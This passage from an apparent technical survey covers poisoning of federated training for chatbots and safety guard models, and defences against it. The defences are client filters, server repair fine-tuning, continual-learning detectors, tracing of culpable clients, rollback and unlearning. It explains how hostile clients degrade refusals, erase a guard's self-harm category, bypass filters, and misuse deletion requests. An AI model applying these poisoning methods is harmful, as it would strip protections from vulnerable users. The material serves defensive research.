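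Such reports are still useful as warnings, because a low figure from one crisis line is a reason to investigate even if the pooled figure looks normal. But a high figure from an unverified client is not evidence that the guard works.

### Filtering examples before training

A filter is meant to remove bad examples before they affect the model. The server can't read the clients' data, so the filter has to run on each client's machine.

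Noh and Baek simulated 20 clients that trained a chatbot, Llama3.1-8B-Instruct, on 1,000 question-and-answer pairs each, 30 percent of them harmful. Each client first ran Llama Guard 3 on its pairs and discarded those it classified as unsafe. As the 0.5 percent figure suggests, this filter was nearly useless until the researchers fine-tuned it on 20,000 pairs from the same benchmark. It then found 73.7 percent of the harmful pairs, and 56.7 percent of the pairs it flagged were harmful. At those rates, filtering reduces the harmful share of the training data from 30 to about 13 percent but also discards about a quarter of the acceptable pairs.

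The filter recovered only part of the lost safety. On AdvBench, the share of harmless replies fell from 99.6 percent before federated training to 72.5 percent after training on unfiltered data. With the filter, it was 81.2 percent.

An 8-billion-parameter filter is too large for most phones. For FedDetox, Zhu and colleagues used distillation, training MobileBERT, a text classifier with 25 million parameters, to reproduce the outputs of the larger Llama Guard 3. They used about 14,000 examples and corrected the label wherever Llama Guard 3 had missed an unsafe one.

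When this small classifier flags a prompt, the client keeps the prompt and pairs it with a standard refusal. It marks the refusal as the preferred response and the original response as the rejected one, so the example now teaches the chatbot to refuse. This worked much better than throwing flagged examples away:

| Training | Harmful AdvBench requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Original model, before federated training | 10.8% |
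| Unfiltered data | 30.8% |
| Flagged examples discarded | 25.6% |
| Flagged examples paired with refusals | 14.0% |

The replacement hardly made the chatbot overcautious. On a test of excessive refusal, the chatbot refused 5.6 percent of safe prompts, compared with 7.2 percent for the original model. However, FedDetox only partly reversed the toxic data's effect on truthfulness. The score on TruthfulQA, a test of truthful answers, was 45.8 percent after training on clean data, 33.9 percent after training on unfiltered data and 38.9 percent with FedDetox.

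A guard model needs a different kind of filter, because it has to train on harmful texts to recognise them. Discarding everything that looks harmful would remove the examples that a specialist joined to contribute. The filter should flag texts where its classification differs from the client's label, such as a text that it classifies as harmful and the client has labelled safe. The client could then send that text to a second annotator. Automatic relabelling would be risky in a category that the filter handles badly, as Llama Guard 3 did with Noh and Baek's data, because a specialist's correct labels would look like mistakes.

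FedDetox doesn't protect against a malicious client, which controls its own machine and can skip the filter, because the server sees only the resulting update. Zhu and colleagues designed it for clients that are unaware of toxic data, and it suits that purpose. In a federation of organisations, it could also help against one dishonest annotator, who can change labels but usually doesn't control the training software.

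### Fine-tuning the shared model on clean examples

The server can repair the shared model without knowing who damaged it. Ye and colleagues proposed such a repair to counter their own attack on a shared chatbot. After the last training round, the server fine-tunes the model for 500 steps on 1,000 examples. Some examples pair harmful requests with refusals, and others pair ordinary requests with helpful answers, which keeps the chatbot useful.

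Ye and colleagues tried three sources for these examples: an existing dataset, a separate language model, and the damaged chatbot itself. To get a refusal, the server adds a reminder that the request is dangerous and asks for a safe response. The table shows the percentage of replies that MD-Judge rated safe when three in ten clients were hostile and the honest clients' data came from LMSYS-Chat. Krum did best of the six robust aggregation methods they tested in this setting.

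| Treatment | Attack with BeaverTails | Attack with MaliciousGen |
|---|---|---|
| No attack, no repair | 66.2 | 66.2 |
| Attack, plain averaging | 26.0 | 11.4 |
| Attack, Krum | 27.9 | 16.7 |
| Repair with existing data | 44.2 | 34.3 |
| Repair with a separate model's examples | 84.2 | 83.1 |
| Repair with the chatbot's own examples | 72.9 | 72.7 |

The chatbot's ordinary usefulness barely changed when a separate model wrote the repair examples. It fell somewhat when the chatbot wrote its own, from 4.14 to 3.73 on MT-Bench after the BeaverTails attack. The choice of aggregation rule made little difference to the repair, and final safety scores were between 82.3 and 88.1 under every rule.

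A repaired model may score higher than the unattacked model and still retain traces of the attack. The same fine-tuning raised an unattacked chatbot trained on WildChat from 43.3 to 74.6, so much of the gain comes from safety training that the honest clients had not provided. On the test that looks for set phrases, the chatbot scored 77.3 after the BeaverTails attack and the best repair, compared with 82.9 without an attack.

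One of their smaller experiments is especially relevant to a federation of ten organisations. When the honest data came from WildChat, a single hostile client lowered the set-phrase score from 79.0 to 54.8, and the repair raised it to 75.8.

Noh and Baek also had the server repair the model during training. They used constitutional AI, in which a language model criticises and revises its own answers according to written principles, then trains on the revisions. The server ran only 50 of these training steps per round, which took about three minutes. Without any filter, this raised the AdvBench score from 72.5 to 96.2 percent, and adding the filter raised it only to 96.3. The server's repair therefore improved the score far more than the filter, which relied on the clients.

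The same approach should work for a guard, but the server would need correctly labelled texts instead of refusals. With 13 categories, 1,000 examples would be about 77 per category, or fewer if some are harmless. The final fine-tuning uses no false labels, so even a modest number of examples could raise recall. If the federation then resumes training with the attacker still present, the attacker can undo the repair.

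A damaged guard couldn't supply its own repair data, because it would label texts in the erased category as safe. The labels would have to come from people or from another guard that still detects the category. The server also needs to keep the repair examples out of its test set. Otherwise the test would measure whether the guard has memorised those texts, rather than whether it can detect the category again.

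### Adding new harms without losing old ones

A consortium that adds a category to its policy has to train the guard further, which can weaken its detection of older categories. New data also changes what honest and hostile updates look like, so a detector trained on earlier examples may fail. Ma, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied this second problem in *Safe-FCL*. Ten clients, three of them hostile, trained a chatbot on four domains of harm in turn, with 100 rounds per domain. After each stage, the researchers tested the chatbot on every domain covered so far.

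Safe-FCL extends the probe from Safe-FedLLM. For each new domain, the server trains its detector on labelled examples of honest and hostile updates, but limits how much this can alter what the detector learned before. If training proposes the change $D$ to one layer of the detector, and the columns of $U$ are the directions that mattered most for earlier domains, the server applies

$$D - (DU)U^\top$$

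This removes the part of the change that lies along the old directions. The server also compares each module of a client's LoRA update with that module's history, and shrinks the module's update if it differs greatly from that history and the detector's suspicion score is high.

The table gives the percentage of replies that MD-Judge rated safe after all four stages.

| Method | Physical and public safety | Privacy | Deception | Digital security |
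|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain FedAvg | 40.3 | 70.2 | 38.9 | 61.1 |
| FLAME | 42.2 | 73.9 | 40.1 | 76.9 |
| Safe-FedLLM, Shadow-Level | 93.9 | 96.0 | 92.5 | 98.8 |
| Safe-FCL | 95.1 | 95.1 | 94.6 | 99.1 |

Safe-FCL's final lead over Shadow-Level is too small to mean much. The percentages are consistent with 429 harmful requests per domain, so the average difference of 0.6 points is about 11 replies out of 1,716. The lead was larger after the third stage, with Safe-FCL at 87.6 and Shadow-Level at 83.4.

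That stage also shows why old categories need retesting. While the clients trained on deception, Safe-FCL's score for physical and public safety fell from 97.7 to 88.8, and it recovered to 95.1 only after the fourth stage. Testing the newest domain alone would have missed the fall.

The evidence that the detector itself forgets less is mixed. In the main experiment, its accuracy on earlier domains fell by 6.5 points with the protection and 8.0 points without it. Two versions of the older Safe-FedLLM detector lost only about 1 point. The protected detector still had the highest average accuracy, at 94.5 percent. When the researchers changed the order of the domains, it forgot almost nothing.

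Ma and colleagues protect the detector and not the chatbot, so the method doesn't directly preserve a guard's recall in old categories. Someone could try the same constraint on a guard's own parameters, but if an attacker had already damaged a category, the constraint might preserve the damage too. Ma and colleagues didn't test the method against attackers who coordinate or adapt to the defence.

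### Tracing a missed item to the clients

A test may show that recall for self-harm content has collapsed without showing which clients caused it. FLForensics, a method from 2024, traces an input that the finished model has misclassified back to the clients responsible.

A simple version of the calculation needs the shared model and the clients' updates from past rounds. Let $x$ be a self-harm text that the guard missed, $z_x$ the guard's raw score for it and $\Delta_k^t$ the update of client $k$ in round $t$. The client's approximate effect on the score, added up over the rounds, is

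$$I_k(x) = \sum_t \frac{n_k}{n}\, \nabla z_x(w_t) \cdot \Delta_k^t$$

A negative value means the client's updates lowered the score. In the earlier example with 50 clients, the five hostile clients would have negative values for self-harm texts, the four specialists would have positive values, and the rest would have values near zero. A detector that measures distance from the majority could confuse the hostile clients with the specialists. Tracing can separate them because the server starts from a text whose correct label it has checked.

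A negative value doesn't prove malice, because an honest organisation with many harmless messages about grief would also lower the guard's score for similar messages about self-harm. The calculation is better used to choose which members to investigate. A contract between the members could allow an independent auditor to inspect a sample of the suspect's labels.

The server must also have kept the updates, which it can't do under secure aggregation. Storage is manageable with LoRA: ten clients that each send a 35 MB update per round produce 35 GB over 100 rounds. The privacy risk is harder to avoid, since someone who broke into the server could use the stored updates to reconstruct private training data.

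### Rolling back and removing an attacker's influence

Once the server knows which client to exclude, the simplest remedy is to roll the model back to the last version that passed the category tests and continue training without the attacker. This discards everything that honest clients have contributed since that version. If the attacker took part from the beginning, the original pretrained model may be the only clean version left.

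Several methods try to keep the honest clients' work. Federated unlearning removes the influence of particular clients or data from a shared model without retraining it from scratch. *FedUP* (Romandini, Borcea and colleagues, 2025) describes two earlier methods that store the full history of updates. FAST subtracts the malicious clients' past contributions from the final model, while FedRecover estimates the updates that the remaining clients would have sent if the server had retrained without the attackers. Subtraction alone is imprecise because the honest clients computed their updates from a poisoned model. If the specialists had sent larger updates to counter the false labels, the extra corrections would remain after the false labels' influence was removed.

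FedUP needs only the models from the latest round. It works in four steps:

1. The server averages the models of the clients identified as malicious, and separately those of the others.
2. For each parameter $j$ it computes $(m_j - b_j)^2\,|w_j|$, where $m_j$ and $b_j$ are the malicious and benign averages and $w_j$ is the value in the shared model.
3. In the benign average, it sets the parameters with the highest results to zero. These are large parameters on which the two groups disagree.
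4. The remaining clients train for a few more rounds to restore what this step has damaged.

In one experiment on CIFAR-10, ten clients held moderately uneven data, and three of them had each swapped 10 percent of their labels. The shared model gave the attackers' false label to 30 percent of the mislabelled images. After FedUP set 4 percent of the weights to zero and the remaining clients trained for two more rounds, this fell to 6 percent, compared with 8 percent for a model trained from scratch without the attackers. Accuracy on the ordinary test set stayed at 78 percent. Across all the label-flipping experiments, recovery took one to four rounds, compared with 19 to 75 for retraining from scratch.

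FedUP depends entirely on the server identifying the right clients, and it assumes that most clients are honest. Romandini and colleagues tested what happens when the server wrongly removes an honest client. In a federation of ten clients with uneven data, accuracy on the removed client's data fell from 91 to 80 percent, while accuracy on the general test set fell only from 75 to 74 percent. They consider the harm limited and recoverable.

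That conclusion probably wouldn't hold for a specialist such as a federation's only crisis line, because no other member could replace its examples. In the experiment, the other clients had images of the same kinds of objects, so their extra training could restore much of the lost knowledge. The experiments also used image classifiers, so they don't show how well the method would work on LoRA matrices in a language model.

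### Deletion requests as an attack

Organisations may also have to remove data for reasons unrelated to security, because laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation give people a right to have their data erased. Federated unlearning lets a server act on such requests, but an attacker can misuse it.

Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025) report in *FedMUA* that malicious deletion requests covering only 0.3 percent of the training data changed the model's prediction for a chosen target in 80 percent of attempts. Their main example is a group of banks that jointly train a credit-rating model. One bank asks the server to unlearn some of its records, but alters their features so that the model forgets more than it should. The model then gives a low rating to another bank's customer who previously had a high one. The attacker doesn't need to know the model's architecture or parameters.

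This attack changes the prediction for one person and is meant to leave others alone, so it isn't category erasure. But unlearning could also erase a category, possibly without anyone altering a record. For example, a guard might train on 400 correctly labeled self-harm texts and 300 harmless texts that it can't distinguish from them. Under the balance formula, it gives every one of these texts a self-harm probability of 400/700, or 0.57, and flags them all. If one member supplied 200 of the self-harm texts and asks the server to delete them, the probability falls to 200/500, or 0.40, and the guard misses the category. An honest crisis line that left the federation could do the same damage by accident.

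Chen and colleagues observed that malicious clients sent much larger updates than normal clients in the initial training rounds, and they propose that the server shrink these updates. This resembles norm clipping and could have a similar drawback, since a specialist's genuine request may also require a large change.

FedUP guards against misuse differently. Clients can't start a removal themselves, and the server waits a minimum number of rounds (for example, ten) between removals, then handles all pending cases together. This prevents attackers from disrupting training by triggering one removal after another. But an attacker could still try to make the detector accuse an honest specialist, and the rule against client-started removals can't apply to privacy requests, which have to come from clients.

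A server that must honour a deletion request can still control when it releases the resulting model. It can apply the deletion to a copy of the model, run the category tests, and fine-tune the copy on its own labelled examples for any category where recall has fallen below the minimum.
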